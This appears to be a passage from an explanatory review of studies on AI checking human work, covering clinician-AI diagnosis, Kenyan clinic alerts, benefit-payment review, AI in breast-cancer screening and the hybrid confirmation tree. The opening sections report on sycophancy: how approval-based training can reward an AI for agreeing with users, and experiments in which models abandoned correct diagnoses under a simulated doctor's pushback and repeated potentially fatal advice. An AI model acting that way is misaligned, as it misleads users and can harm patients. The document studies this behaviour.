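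Suppose a user suspects pneumonia when the patient has a blood clot in the lung. A person rating the AI's answers may share the user's belief or be unable to check it, and so could prefer a fluent answer that confirms pneumonia to one that disputes it. Because the rating records only approval, training rewards the agreement and cannot penalise the error. Over many such ratings, the AI develops sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right.

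An instruction to ignore the doctor's answer has to overcome that tendency while the answer is still in the text the model uses to generate its own. Everett and colleagues suggest sycophancy as an explanation but did not test it. A model could also rely on the doctor's list because doctors' lists in its training data are usually good.

### Tests on newer models

Several of the same researchers later measured what happens when the doctor is wrong. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They ran the models in 21 settings, which differed mainly in how much the model reasoned before answering. Each model diagnosed each case alone, then with an expert's notes that included the right diagnosis, and then with flawed notes. The flawed notes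 left out the right diagnosis and suggested next steps that an inexperienced doctor might take, some of them dangerous. The researchers again prompted the models to do their own analysis and not to mimic the doctor.

The flawed notes reduced how often the models listed the right diagnosis by 5.4 percentage points on average. GPT-4o's rate fell by 29.8 points. GPT-5's fell by 10.4 points without reasoning but only 2 to 4 points at its higher reasoning settings, and Gemini 3 Pro's hardly fell at all. More reasoning made no consistent difference to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The expert's notes raised the average by 20.4 points, though the models could have achieved much of that gain by copying.

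The models also repeated dangerous advice. GPT-4o repeated 78% of the potentially fatal suggestions at least once in 20 attempts, compared with 26% for GPT-5 and 11% for Gemini 3 Pro at their highest reasoning settings.

In a further experiment, a simulated doctor argued with the model about its final diagnosis. The doctor argued for the right answer when the model was wrong and for a plausible wrong answer when it was right.

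| Model | Switched to the right answer when wrong | Switched to the wrong answer when right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 97% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3, without reasoning | 94% | 75% |
| GPT-5, without reasoning | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 26–28% | 6–7% |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | 12% | 7% |

A good reviewer would score high in the first column and low in the second. GPT-4o gave way to almost any argument, so a doctor who disputed one of its correct objections would nearly always get it to drop the objection. Reasoning made GPT-5 much harder to talk out of both right and wrong answers, but seems to have made it only somewhat better at telling good arguments from bad.

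Whether the doctor gave reasons also mattered, but the effect differed by model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave up a right answer 43% of the time when the doctor gave reasons for the wrong diagnosis and 74% of the time when the doctor merely asserted it. GPT-5, run without reasoning, switched more often when the doctor gave reasons.

When the researchers added a statement to the prompt that the doctor was not confident, three models (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) recovered the accuracy they had lost to flawed notes and kept the benefit of good ones. But GPT-5 still repeated many of the most dangerous suggestions. The newest models in the study were GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, so the figures may not hold for models released later in 2026. The models differed so much that a hospital would have to test the one it planned to use.

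### A second look at chest X-rays

*Beyond the First Read* (Vutukuri, Awasthi and colleagues, 2025) presents RADAR, a system that looks for perceptual errors, in which a radiologist fails to notice an abnormality that is visible on an X-ray. After the radiologist has finished, an image detector draws boxes around suspicious areas. It doesn't receive the radiologist's marks, so it cannot copy them. A separate step compares the two sets of boxes and flags any area that only the detector marked.

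No public collection of real perceptual errors existed, so Vutukuri and colleagues simulated them. They took X-rays that radiologists had already annotated and deleted one mark from about 30% of the abnormal images. RADAR found 78% of the abnormalities whose marks had been deleted, and 44% of its referrals were correct. For every 100 missed abnormalities, it would therefore find 78 and raise about 99 false alerts. The researchers think this moderate precision is useful because it encourages radiologists to examine each suggestion, but it could equally teach them to dismiss suggestions.

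The 78% probably overstates RADAR's performance on real errors. Random deletion removes obvious and subtle findings alike, whereas radiologists tend to miss the subtle ones, which are likely to be harder for software as well. RADAR also checks only for missed abnormalities. It cannot flag a mark that the radiologist should not have made, and it does not flag a missed abnormality that overlaps even slightly with something the radiologist did mark.

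### Alerts in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has studied with real patients whether busy people act on alerts, which deleted annotations can't show. Most patients see clinical officers, who train for three years and then spend a year as supervised interns. A tool called AI Consult, built on GPT-4o, reads the officers' notes during the visit and returns a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal opens a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge, but she or he can leave the decision unchanged. One officer told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool had helped her catch a heart defect in an infant who otherwise "would have just gone home."

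*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without the tool. For officers without it, the software ran silently, so the researchers could see what it would have flagged. Independent physicians then rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool. Officers who had it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or one fewer diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error in every 14.

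Most of this gain came after Penda worked to get officers to respond to the alerts. At first, 35–40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, whether or not the officer could see the alerts. Penda made the software faster, coached the officers and showed each of them how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with their colleagues'. The rate then fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others. Over the same period, the reduction in treatment errors grew from 4%, which could have been chance, to 13%.

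Timing also mattered. In early tests, the software checked the notes when the officer sent a patient to the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the officer had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back, so Penda had the software check each part of the notes as the officer finished it.

A falling rate of unresolved alerts is not proof of better decisions, because it falls just as much when an officer gives in to a false alert. The physicians' ratings provide a separate check on the colours:

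| Final signal | Visits with a diagnostic error | Visits with a treatment error |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 46% | 68% |
| Yellow | 35% | 54% |
| Green | 21% | 34% |

The colours gave some indication of whether a visit contained an error, but a third of the visits with a green signal for treatment still had a treatment error. For diagnostic tests, the signal had no relation to the error rate. These figures are rough because two physicians rating the same visit often disagreed about whether there was an error. The physicians also judged only the written notes, so an officer who wrote fuller notes in response to alerts could seem to be giving better care. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

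*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial that measured what happened to patients. Researchers randomly assigned 103 of Penda's officers to work with or without AI Consult and followed more than 9,000 patients for 14 days. Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients whose officer had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the plausible range was from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial did not show a benefit for patients, though it could easily have missed a modest one because so few treatments failed. As in the earlier study, experts rated officers' notes more highly when they had the tool.

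The trial also shows that officers often failed to follow good advice fully. A panel of experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them to be mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered the officer's response unjustified in 716 cases. Even after subtracting every alert that an officer followed fully and every alert that the panel did not consider sound, at least 439 cases remain in which an officer did not fully follow good advice and, in the panel's view, had no good reason. Officers in this trial had no extra incentives to use the tool, which may partly explain why they did not follow more of its good advice.

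### Errors that leave no trace

Even if an AI flagged every visible error and people acted on every alert, errors that the record does not reveal would remain. The simulation in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* shows how much this can matter. It tests whether AI review before payment could bring US states' error rates for food-benefit payments below 6%. From October 2027, states at or above that rate will have to pay part of the cost of the benefits.

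It starts from real errors that auditors had found, each with a recorded cause, and assumes that only some causes are visible in the case file. An AI could notice that a caseworker had typed in a different wage from the one on the pay stub, but not that the applicant had a job they never mentioned. Of the 27 jurisdictions that start at or above the threshold, AI review alone brings 19 below it, assuming the 80% detection and 80% correction rates given earlier. The table shows how changing each assumption on its own affects that number.

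| Assumption | Jurisdictions brought below 6% |
|---|---|
| Main assumptions | 19 |
| AI flags 60% of visible errors | 17 |
| AI flags all visible errors | 21 |
| Reviewers correct all the real errors flagged | 21 |
| Only policy, data-entry and calculation errors are visible | 14 |
| Unreported and inaccurate information is visible too | 27 |

Perfect error detection by the AI would bring only two more jurisdictions below the threshold, while access to the information it lacks would bring eight more. Massachusetts, for example, would stay above the threshold even if AI review caught every error visible to it. Ordinary human review of high-risk cases brings 25 jurisdictions below the threshold, more than AI review does, because reviewers can sometimes find kinds of errors that the AI cannot. Combining human and AI review brings 26 below it, typically at about a seventh of the cost of human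 review alone.

That saving depends heavily on the simulation's assumptions about reviewers. It assumes that checking an AI flag takes 5 minutes and corrects a real error 80% of the time, while checking one part of a file without a flag takes 10 minutes and succeeds 50% of the time. If the unaided check also succeeds 80% of the time, human review alone costs 2.8 times as much as the combination, instead of seven times. The simulation also assumes that false flags waste reviewers' time but never lead them to change a correct payment. How well a language model would find these errors in real case files is still unknown.

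An AI can notice an omission if the record has a place for the missing item. AI Consult raises a red alert when an officer leaves out a patient's vital signs, and an AI reading a benefits file could notice that a caseworker had skipped a required check. But if an officer never asks about an important symptom and the notes coherently describe the wrong illness, the software may well return a green signal. The benefit auditors found undisclosed income and similar errors by interviewing people again and collecting new information, which a review of the existing file cannot replace.

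## AI as a second reader in breast screening

In many European screening programmes, two readers checked each other's work long before AI arrived. Follow-up eventually shows which reader was right, so researchers can measure what changes when software does one of the two readings.

### Double reading and arbitration

A second human reader finds many cancers that the first misses. In the Danish programme studied in *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, the first reader alone found 63.7% of the cancers that were diagnosed within two years, while double reading with arbitration found 73.9%. Specificity stayed at about 98%, because arbitration removed roughly as many false alarms as the second reader added.

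Arbitrators spend most of their time on healthy women. According to *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms*, 88 of every 1,000 examinations in a Norwegian sample went to a consensus meeting and 32 led to a recall. Screening found cancer in only about 6 of the 1,000 women, and nearly 2 more developed symptoms of cancer before their next invitation.

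The two readings in double reading are often not fully independent. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) studied five UK screening services. In four of them, the second reader could see the first reader's decision. Three services arbitrated only disagreements, and two arbitrated every recall.

When an AI system reads mammograms without access to the first radiologist's opinion, its assessment differs from that opinion more often than a second radiologist's does. The Norwegian researchers simulated replacing one radiologist with an AI system that flagged 5.8% of mammograms, the same share as the average radiologist. The share of mammograms sent to consensus rose from 8.8% to 10.4%. These figures imply that two radiologists both flag about 2.8% of mammograms, but a radiologist and the AI both flag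 only about 1.2%. The additional disagreements create more chances to catch errors, but also more work for the people who resolve them.

### Where the software can go

The software can replace the second reader. It can also read first, with a person reviewing its marks, or read last, to check mammograms that two people have passed as normal. In triage, its score determines how many people look at each mammogram.

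*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) pooled 13 studies covering about a million examinations. Replacing one of the two readers with AI kept cancer detection about the same as in ordinary double reading. Its effect on recalls was unclear, with a plausible range from 10% fewer to 39% more. Using AI for triage also kept detection similar, while reducing recalls by 11% and initial readings by 44% to 70%.

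Most of these studies added the software to old screening records. In three of the replacement studies, when the AI disagreed with the first reader, the researchers looked up the original arbitrators' decision or, if there had been no arbitration, the original second reader's, so nobody in those simulations had to look at an AI's mark and decide whether to believe it.

### What the software finds alone

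Kelly and colleagues tested version 1.2 of Google's mammography system on the records of 115,973 women, with 39 months of follow-up. On its own, the system flagged 54.1% of the cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader, but its specificity was slightly lower (94.3% versus 95.2%). It did especially well on women attending for the first time, who have no earlier images for comparison. It would have recalled 7.1% of these women, compared with the first reader's 11.8%, and it found slightly more of their cancers.

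The software also flagged 25.0% of interval cancers, which are cancers that cause symptoms after a clear screen and before the next one. Two human readers had passed these women as normal. The software marked the exact tumour in only 58.1% of the interval cancers it flagged, or about one in seven of all interval cancers. In the other flagged cases, it identified the right woman but marked the wrong place, sometimes in the wrong breast.

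When Kelly and colleagues simulated replacing the second reader with AI, cancer detection rose by 17.7% at services that arbitrate every recall and by 20.2% at those that arbitrate only disagreements. A companion study then tested how much of that gain would remain after people arbitrated.

### Replacing the second reader

Warren and colleagues selected 50,000 women from two London screening centres. The AI could not process the mammograms of 4,354 of them, for reasons such as breast implants or extra images, and the researchers excluded 44 more because of poor records. For the remaining 45,602, they compared the two people who had originally read each mammogram with the first reader plus the AI.

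Either pair could send a case to arbitration. One centre arbitrated only disagreements, and the other arbitrated every recall. This produced 8,732 arbitrations, 3,449 for the human pairs and 5,283 for the pairs with AI. Twenty-two accredited readers, working two at a time, made a new decision on each case. They first saw the current and earlier mammograms, then the original readers' notes and, where applicable, the AI's boxes around suspicious areas.

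The person and the AI did no worse than two people. After arbitration, sensitivity was 49.2% with AI and 48.0% without, and specificity was 96.8% and 96.5%. The researchers had decided in advance to accept a loss of up to five percentage points on either measure, so the AI arrangement passed easily. (Sensitivity is low because the 39-month follow-up counts many cancers that nobody had seen at the time.)

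Counts calculated from the published percentages show what arbitration did along the way:

| When the cancer came to light | Cancers | Two people: flagged by either | Two people: recalled after arbitration | Person and AI: flagged by either | Person and AI: recalled after arbitration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At this screen | 352 | 352 | 326 | 349 | 325 |
| Between screens | 136 | 21 | 8 | 44 | 12 |
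| At the next screen | 235 | 30 | 13 | 80 | 19 |
| Total | 723 | 403 | 347 | 473 | 356 |

Before arbitration, the pair with AI flagged 17% more cancers than the human pair, almost exactly the gain in Kelly and colleagues' simulation. After arbitration, the advantage was under 3%, which could easily be due to chance. The arbitrators had classified as normal most of the cancers that the AI might have detected months or years earlier.

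The first row of the table favours the human readers. A cancer counts as found at this screen only if the original readers recalled the woman, so they score 352 out of 352 by definition. Arbitration is noisy even without AI. When the study's arbitrators reconsidered the human pairs' cases, they dismissed 26 cancers that the original process had caught.

The arbitrators correctly overruled the AI for 2,307 (74%) of the 3,124 healthy women it would have recalled. They also overruled it for 93 women who did have cancer. Thirteen of those cancers were found at the original screen, 28 appeared between screens and 52 were found at the next screen. The arbitrators therefore spared about 25 healthy women a recall for each woman with cancer whose AI flag they dismissed. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much worse a delayed diagnosis is than an unnecessary recall.

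Many of the 93 were also less clear-cut than "correct AI recall" suggests. The researchers knew the tumour's location in 84 of them. In 36, the AI had not marked the tumour, so arbitrators who saw nothing suspicious in the marked area were right about that area, but the woman had cancer elsewhere. In 20, the AI had marked the tumour along with other areas, and in four, the woman had more than one cancer and the AI had found one. In the remaining 24, the AI had marked only the tumour. These are the most worrying dismissals, because the arbitrators were looking at the right spot with no other marks to distract them.

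Earlier mammograms probably explain some of the dismissals. Three-quarters of the 93 women had earlier images, compared with half of all women whose cases went to arbitration in the AI arm. The arbitrators could see those images, but the AI could not. A patch that has looked the same for three years is usually harmless, so arbitrators normally have good reason to overrule the AI when they see no change, but sometimes the patch is a slow-growing tumour. The AI had also drawn more than twice as many false boxes on these women's images as on those of women with cancer in general. In a survey after the study, 15 of 21 readers said they "somewhat trusted" the tool, and 12 complained that it was too sensitive to calcifications, small calcium deposits that are often benign.

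Some tumours may also have been too faint for anyone to act on. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, Moshina, Larsen and colleagues (2026) had three Norwegian radiologists re-examine 46 interval cancers, knowing where each tumour was. A different AI system had marked the right place in 16 of them. The radiologists saw an obvious tumour or a subtle sign that might have justified a recall in only 10 of those 16. The sample is small and the images were three-dimensional, unlike those in London, but the result suggests that arbitrators would dismiss a fair number of accurate marks however much they trusted the software.

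Replacing the second reader with AI also moved work from reading to arbitration. Human readings fell by 46%, allowing for the women whose mammograms the software could not process. Arbitrations rose by 22% at the centre that already arbitrated every recall, and by 142%, from 891 to 2,158, at the one that arbitrated only disagreements. Warren and colleagues assume that an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading, and estimate that total reading time would fall by 36% at one centre and 44% at the other. Applying the same assumption to their published counts gives a reduction of about a third at both. Either reduction would help a service short of radiologists, provided that the readers whose time it frees are also qualified to arbitrate.

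### Running the software in live clinics

Testing software on old records can't show whether it will behave the same way on new ones. Kelly and colleagues therefore connected the system to two London services, covering 12 screening sites, between November 2023 and February 2024. It read 9,266 women's mammograms with no effect on their care. It usually finished within about 18 minutes of the screening, while the first human reading typically came after two days.

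The researchers had set the software's cut-offs using images from around 2016, and these were too low for the new images. The AI would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. After about two weeks, the researchers raised the cut-offs, aiming to keep the AI's recall rate within two percentage points of the first reader's. The AI's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%, compared with 4.7% for the first readers at both services, so the second service still missed the target by more than three percentage points.

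New equipment was one likely cause. In the older records, the software recalled 10.9% of women whose images came from a newer model of mammography machine and 6.3% of those whose images came from the same maker's older model. Human readers had also become less likely to recall women over the years. If the software had been in live use with its original settings, arbitrators would have faced many false alarms and risked alert fatigue.

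Screening detected cancer in only 73 women in the live test, too few to measure accuracy precisely or to compare groups of patients. The test also revealed practical obstacles, as the national screening software could not record an AI's reading automatically and eight of the nine services the researchers interviewed still ran their workflow on paper.

### The AI reads first

In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a group in Strasbourg tested AI as the first reader. They used mammograms from 220 women, who had 95 cancers between them. Either a commercial AI system or one of five radiologists read each case first and drew boxes around anything suspicious. Four other radiologists then each read all 220 cases as second readers. They could accept, delete or add boxes, and their decision was final, with no arbitration.

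For each second reader, the researchers randomised both whether the first reading came from the AI or a radiologist and whether the second reader knew which. All the boxes were drawn in the same style, so their appearance did not reveal the source.

Final decisions were less accurate when the AI had read first, at 80.8% against 85.0%. Yet when the first reading was wrong, second readers were more likely to put it right if it came from the AI. After allowing for whether the first reading was right, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high with the AI first. The two results sound contradictory, but accuracy before and after the second reading reconciles them:

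| | AI alone | After second reader | Radiologist alone | After second reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 74.0% | 80.8% | 84.5% | 85.0% |
| Sensitivity | 83.6% | 85.2% | 84.3% | 90.7% |
| Specificity | 71.5% | 79.5% | 84.5% | 83.6% |

The AI's accuracy started about ten points below the radiologists'. The researchers had set its cut-off to match the radiologists' average sensitivity, and at that setting it raised many more false alarms than they did. Second readers improved the AI's accuracy by nearly seven points and the radiologists' by only half a point, which narrowed the gap but did not close it. They corrected a larger share of the AI's errors, but the AI had made many more to begin with, so more remained.

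Second readers improved the AI's results mainly by removing many of its false alarms. They rarely found cancers that it had missed, whereas they raised the sensitivity of the radiologists' readings by more than six percentage points. They therefore mainly scrutinized the boxes the AI had drawn, and paid much less attention to the parts of the image it had left blank. This agrees with the British experiment described earlier, in which the harm came from missing prompts. AuntMinnie reports that the researchers who ran that experiment have since suggested that vendors set their products to prioritize avoiding misses, because readers may dismiss false prompts anyway.

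Second readers also seem to have been more likely to overrule a correct reading if it came from the AI than if it came from a radiologist. They disagreed with about 20% of the AI's readings and 7% of the radiologists'. Combined with the accuracy figures, these rates imply that second readers corrected about half of the AI's errors and a quarter of the radiologists', but replaced roughly 9% of the AI's correct readings and 4% of the radiologists' with wrong ones. These estimates are rough because the published figures don't all agree. In counts that pool both kinds of first reader, second readers corrected 213 of 446 wrong readings and made 68 of 1,314 correct ones wrong. Those 68 included 13 cancers that a second reader deleted, all of which the AI had marked.

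Second readers recognised some of the AI's false alarms more easily than others, depending on what the marked area looked like. They removed 63% of the false boxes around large benign calcifications, 46% of those around small ones and 21% of those around benign masses. A large calcification looks familiar and harmless, but ruling out cancer in a mass often takes another test.

Telling second readers who had read first raised their correction rate from 13.6% to 19.1%. These percentages match 60 and 84 out of 440 readings, so they appear to be shares of all readings, not just the wrong ones. The rate may have risen because the second readers had received a page on the AI's accuracy and common mistakes, which is useful only to someone who knows that the AI drew the boxes. The Greek teachers described earlier had no such guidance, and an "AI" label made them worse at correcting a harsh grade.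 But disclosure did not stop second readers from deleting boxes that marked cancers, as seven of the 13 deletions happened when the reader knew that the boxes came from the AI.

These radiologists resisted wrong AI readings far better than those in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment with planted errors, but they also worked in an unusual setting, where nearly two in five of the women had cancer and no earlier mammograms were available. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* shows how much a high proportion of cancers can change radiologists' behaviour. When radiologists without AI reread 758 examinations, half of them cancers, their specificity was 67%, compared with 98% when the same examinations went through ordinary screening. The Strasbourg researchers estimate that their readers would have recalled 17% to 21% of women in a normal population, several times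 the usual rate. The comparison between AI and human first readers is more trustworthy than the rates, since the same people read both kinds of case under the same conditions.

### An extra reader after two people

The GEMINI study put AI into live use in north-east Scotland in 2023. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 10,889 women. Two people read each mammogram as usual, with a third settling disagreements, and none of them could see the AI's output. That output was used only if they decided not to recall a woman the AI had flagged for recall. Two or three senior readers then re-examined her mammogram with the AI's marks visible.

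This happened for 1,345 women. The senior readers recalled 55, and 11 of those had cancer. Ordinary double reading had found 106 cancers, so the extra step raised detection by 10.4%, or one more cancer per 1,000 women screened. Seven of the 11 cancers were invasive. In four cases, the AI prompted another review of a woman whom the arbitrator had cleared after the human readers disagreed.

Nearly two-thirds of the reviews took 30 seconds or less, and readers most often dismissed the AI's mark because an earlier mammogram looked the same. One in five of the recalled women had cancer, about the same proportion as in the centre's routine recalls, so the readers were choosing sensibly from a long list of mostly false alarms. The number of cancers they dismissed is still unknown because the three-year follow-up is not complete.

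Adding the extra reader cannot cause a cancer found by double reading to be missed, because it affects only women who would otherwise not be recalled. However, De Vries and colleagues found that it increased the number of human readings by 6% and recalls by 11.3%.

The study's better-known result, a 10.4% gain in detection with no more recalls and up to 31% less work, combines this live arrangement with a simulation in which the AI replaced the second reader whenever it and the first reader agreed that a mammogram was normal. The saving reaches 31% only if one person reviews each of the AI's extra flags. It falls to 25% with two reviewers and 19% with three, and the live reviews used two or three. The saving in work is therefore a projection, although the 11 extra cancers were observed.

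A larger Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, also used AI as a third reader, but sent its flags to the same consensus meeting as the radiologists' flags. Radiology Business' *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling* gives the results for 54,991 women:

| Who flagged the mammogram | Share recalled | Share of recalled women with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist only | 14.2% | 3.4% |
| AI only | 4.6% | 22% |
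| One radiologist and the AI | 38.6% | 25% |

Participants in the meetings recalled women three times as often when only a radiologist had flagged the mammogram as when only the AI had. But for every 1,000 mammograms flagged by one party alone, the AI's flags led to about 10 cancer diagnoses and the radiologists' to about 5. Women recalled on an AI flag were therefore much more likely to have cancer. That difference would be surprising if participants had applied the same standard to both, so they seem to have demanded much stronger evidence before acting on an AI flag. This doesn't prove that there were more cancers among the flags they dismissed, since the cases they recalled may have been the obvious ones.

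### Letting the AI decide how many people read

The MASAI trial in Sweden is the only one of these studies that randomly assigned women to screening with or without AI. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report its final results, covering nearly 106,000 women, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Half the women had standard double reading. For the other half, AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. According to Sossavi and colleagues, one radiologist read mammograms scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The radiologists could see the software's marks on mammograms scoring 8 or more. They were to recall women whose mammograms were in the riskiest 1% unless the alarm was obviously false.

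MASAI therefore tested a combination of changes, not AI as a replacement for the second reader. The software assigned most women's mammograms to one human reader instead of two. For the women it rated at highest risk, it kept both readers and added its own marks. The trial can show whether the combination works, but not how much of the effect came from the marks, the allocation of readers or the instruction about the top 1%.

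The package worked well. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Earlier results from the trial, which AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* summarises, showed 29% more cancers detected and 44% less reading for radiologists. (The headline is wrong about interval cancers, which did not increase.)

The final analysis mainly examined whether AI reduced interval cancers, which appear between screens. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or 12% fewer. The plausible range runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the trial rules out a large increase but doesn't establish a decrease. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large ones (38 against 48), which is encouraging, though the researchers present these counts only as description.

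The trial calculated sensitivity as the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so sensitivity could rise clearly while interval cancers hardly changed. The published rates and the group sizes in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* imply about 338 cancers found at screening and 82 interval cancers with AI, compared with 262 and 93 without it. If the AI group had also had 93 interval cancers, its sensitivity would still have been about 78%.

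Most of the improvement in sensitivity therefore comes from the 76 or so extra cancers found at screening, and only a little from the 11 fewer that appeared afterwards. Some of the extra cancers would presumably have been found at a later screen, and finding them sooner may still help. Others might never have caused symptoms. Two years of follow-up cannot separate these two groups, so the rise in sensitivity is good evidence that the AI-supported readers found more cancers, but weaker evidence of how many women benefited.

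Triage can also use the software's uncertainty instead of its estimate of risk. AuntMinnieEurope's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* describes a Dutch strategy that divided the reading between AI and radiologists and aimed to identify the examinations on which the AI was unreliable. The strategy reduced radiologists' workload by 38% without changing recall or detection rates. But the radiologists also made more mistakes on the examinations the AI was uncertain about. If a service sends them only those examinations, their error rate will be higher than their record in ordinary screening suggests.

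## How to keep the two judgments independent

In the breast-screening studies, arbitrators saw the earlier readers' conclusions before they decided, so those conclusions could sway them. A procedure called the hybrid confirmation tree keeps the judgments independent. For a yes-or-no decision, a person and an AI system first judge the case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person judges the case without seeing either answer, and that decision is final. Nobody revises an answer after seeing the AI's, which removes the opportunity for automation bias.

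### The arithmetic of the tree

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, work out how accurate this should be. Suppose each person is right with probability $p_H$, the AI is right with probability $p_A$, and all their errors are independent. The tree then gives the right answer with probability

$$p_Hp_A + p_H(1-p_A)p_H + (1-p_H)p_Ap_H.$$

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. The second covers cases where the AI is wrong and the tie-breaker sides with the first person. The third covers cases where the first person is wrong and the tie-breaker sides with the AI.

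This is a majority vote among two people and an AI, except that the second person judges only the disputed cases. The tree is right if at least one of the two people agrees with a correct AI, or if both people are right when the AI is wrong. If each person is right 75% of the time, the tree is right in 94% of the cases that the AI gets right, but in only 56% of those it gets wrong, compared with 75% for one person working alone.

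If the judgments are independent, the tree beats the AI alone as long as the AI's odds of being right are below the square of a person's odds. Someone who is right 75% of the time has odds of 3 to 1, so the tree should beat any AI that is right less than 90% of the time (odds of 9 to 1).

Results on real data are less favourable. Berger and colleagues applied the tree to six published datasets on skin cancer, faked videos, geopolitical forecasts and criminal rearrest. The tree was 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote of three people and used 28% to 44% fewer human judgments. But the AI alone was more accurate than the tree in all six datasets, even the rearrest data, where the AI was only slightly better than people. This is probably because the judges' errors overlapped. In five of the six datasets, people agreed with one another more than with the AI, but they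 also agreed with the AI more than their accuracies alone would explain.

An organisation can influence which errors the tree makes by moving the AI's cut-off. If the AI flags nearly every case, an alarm from either person is usually enough to flag a case, which suits cancer screening, where the aim is to miss few cancers. If the AI flags almost nothing, both people have to raise the alarm, which suits an investor who wants to avoid bad projects.

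### The tree compared with AI advice

Most organisations use AI as an adviser, so the more practical comparison is with a person who sees the AI's recommendation and then decides. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, give a formula for this arrangement too. Let $u$ be the share of correct advice that people adopt when it contradicts their own answer, and $k$ the share of wrong advice that they reject when it contradicts their own answer. If people never abandon an answer that the AI shares, the accuracy of the advised person is

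$$p_Hp_A + p_H(1-p_A)k + (1-p_H)p_Au.$$

The two formulas differ only in how disagreements are resolved. With advice, the outcome depends on whether people can tell good advice from bad, while the tree requires a second person who is good at the task itself.

The researchers compared the two arrangements on ten datasets with over 41,000 judgments by 1,229 people. The cases included skin lesions, growths seen during colonoscopy, faked videos, news headlines, online reviews and predictions of rearrest. They worked out what the tree would have decided, rather than running it live, by taking people who had judged the same case without AI and pairing them in every possible order.

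The tree was more accurate than advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, although the smallest gain, on beer reviews, is too small to matter. The pooled gain was 4.45 points. A simple average of the ten results gives about 3.4 points. The pooled figure is probably higher because the rearrest data, which make up more than 60% of the cases, showed one of the largest gains. The tree also costs more than advice, because a second person had to settle 20% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. (The main text gives 22% as the minimum, but the detailed results show 20% for expert colonoscopists.)

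The tree was right 10.4 percentage points more often than people with advice when the AI was right, but 11.9 points less often when the AI was wrong. In the cases where the AI was wrong, the tree also did 17.2 points worse than people working alone. It did better overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases. If those gaps stayed the same, giving people advice would work better than the tree for any AI that was right less than about 53% of the time.

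People who received advice mostly kept their own answers. When the AI disagreed with them, they adopted its advice in only 34% of the cases where it was right and rejected it in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. Tie-breakers, who didn't know the AI's answer, were right in 71% of the disputes where the AI was right and 47% of those where it was wrong.

The table applies these rates to an invented office where people are right 75% of the time, the AI is right 80% of the time, and their first judgments are independent. Each entry in the last three columns is a share of all cases.

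| First judgments | Share of cases | Right with an independent tie-breaker | Right with the measured tie-breaker rates | Right with advice at the measured uptake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| Person right, AI wrong | 15% | 11.3% | 7.1% | 12.0% |
| Person wrong, AI right | 20% | 15.0% | 14.2% | 6.8% |
| Both wrong | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | 86.3% | 81.3% | 78.8% |

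A fully independent tie-breaker would be right in 75% of disputes, whether the AI was right or wrong. The measured rate is close to 75% when the AI is right but far below it when the AI is wrong. Eckhardt and Lee's model of case difficulty predicts this gap, because a case that misleads the AI is probably hard for people too. Most of the tree's theoretical advantage therefore disappears in practice, and the remaining advantage comes from people's reluctance to adopt correct advice.

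The invented office would do slightly better by following the AI every time (80%) than by letting people decide with its advice. The tree's lead over the AI alone is also fragile. Across the ten datasets, the first person disagreed with the AI and the AI was right in 21% of all cases; in another 13%, they disagreed and the AI was wrong. At the measured rates, tie-breakers would correct about six of the AI's errors in every 100 cases and overturn about six of its right answers, so the tree would be about as accurate as the AI alone. The main reason for using the tree would then be that law or ethics requires a person to approve the decision. Berger and colleagues make this argument, noting that a human expert can bear legal responsibility for a decision and an algorithm can't.

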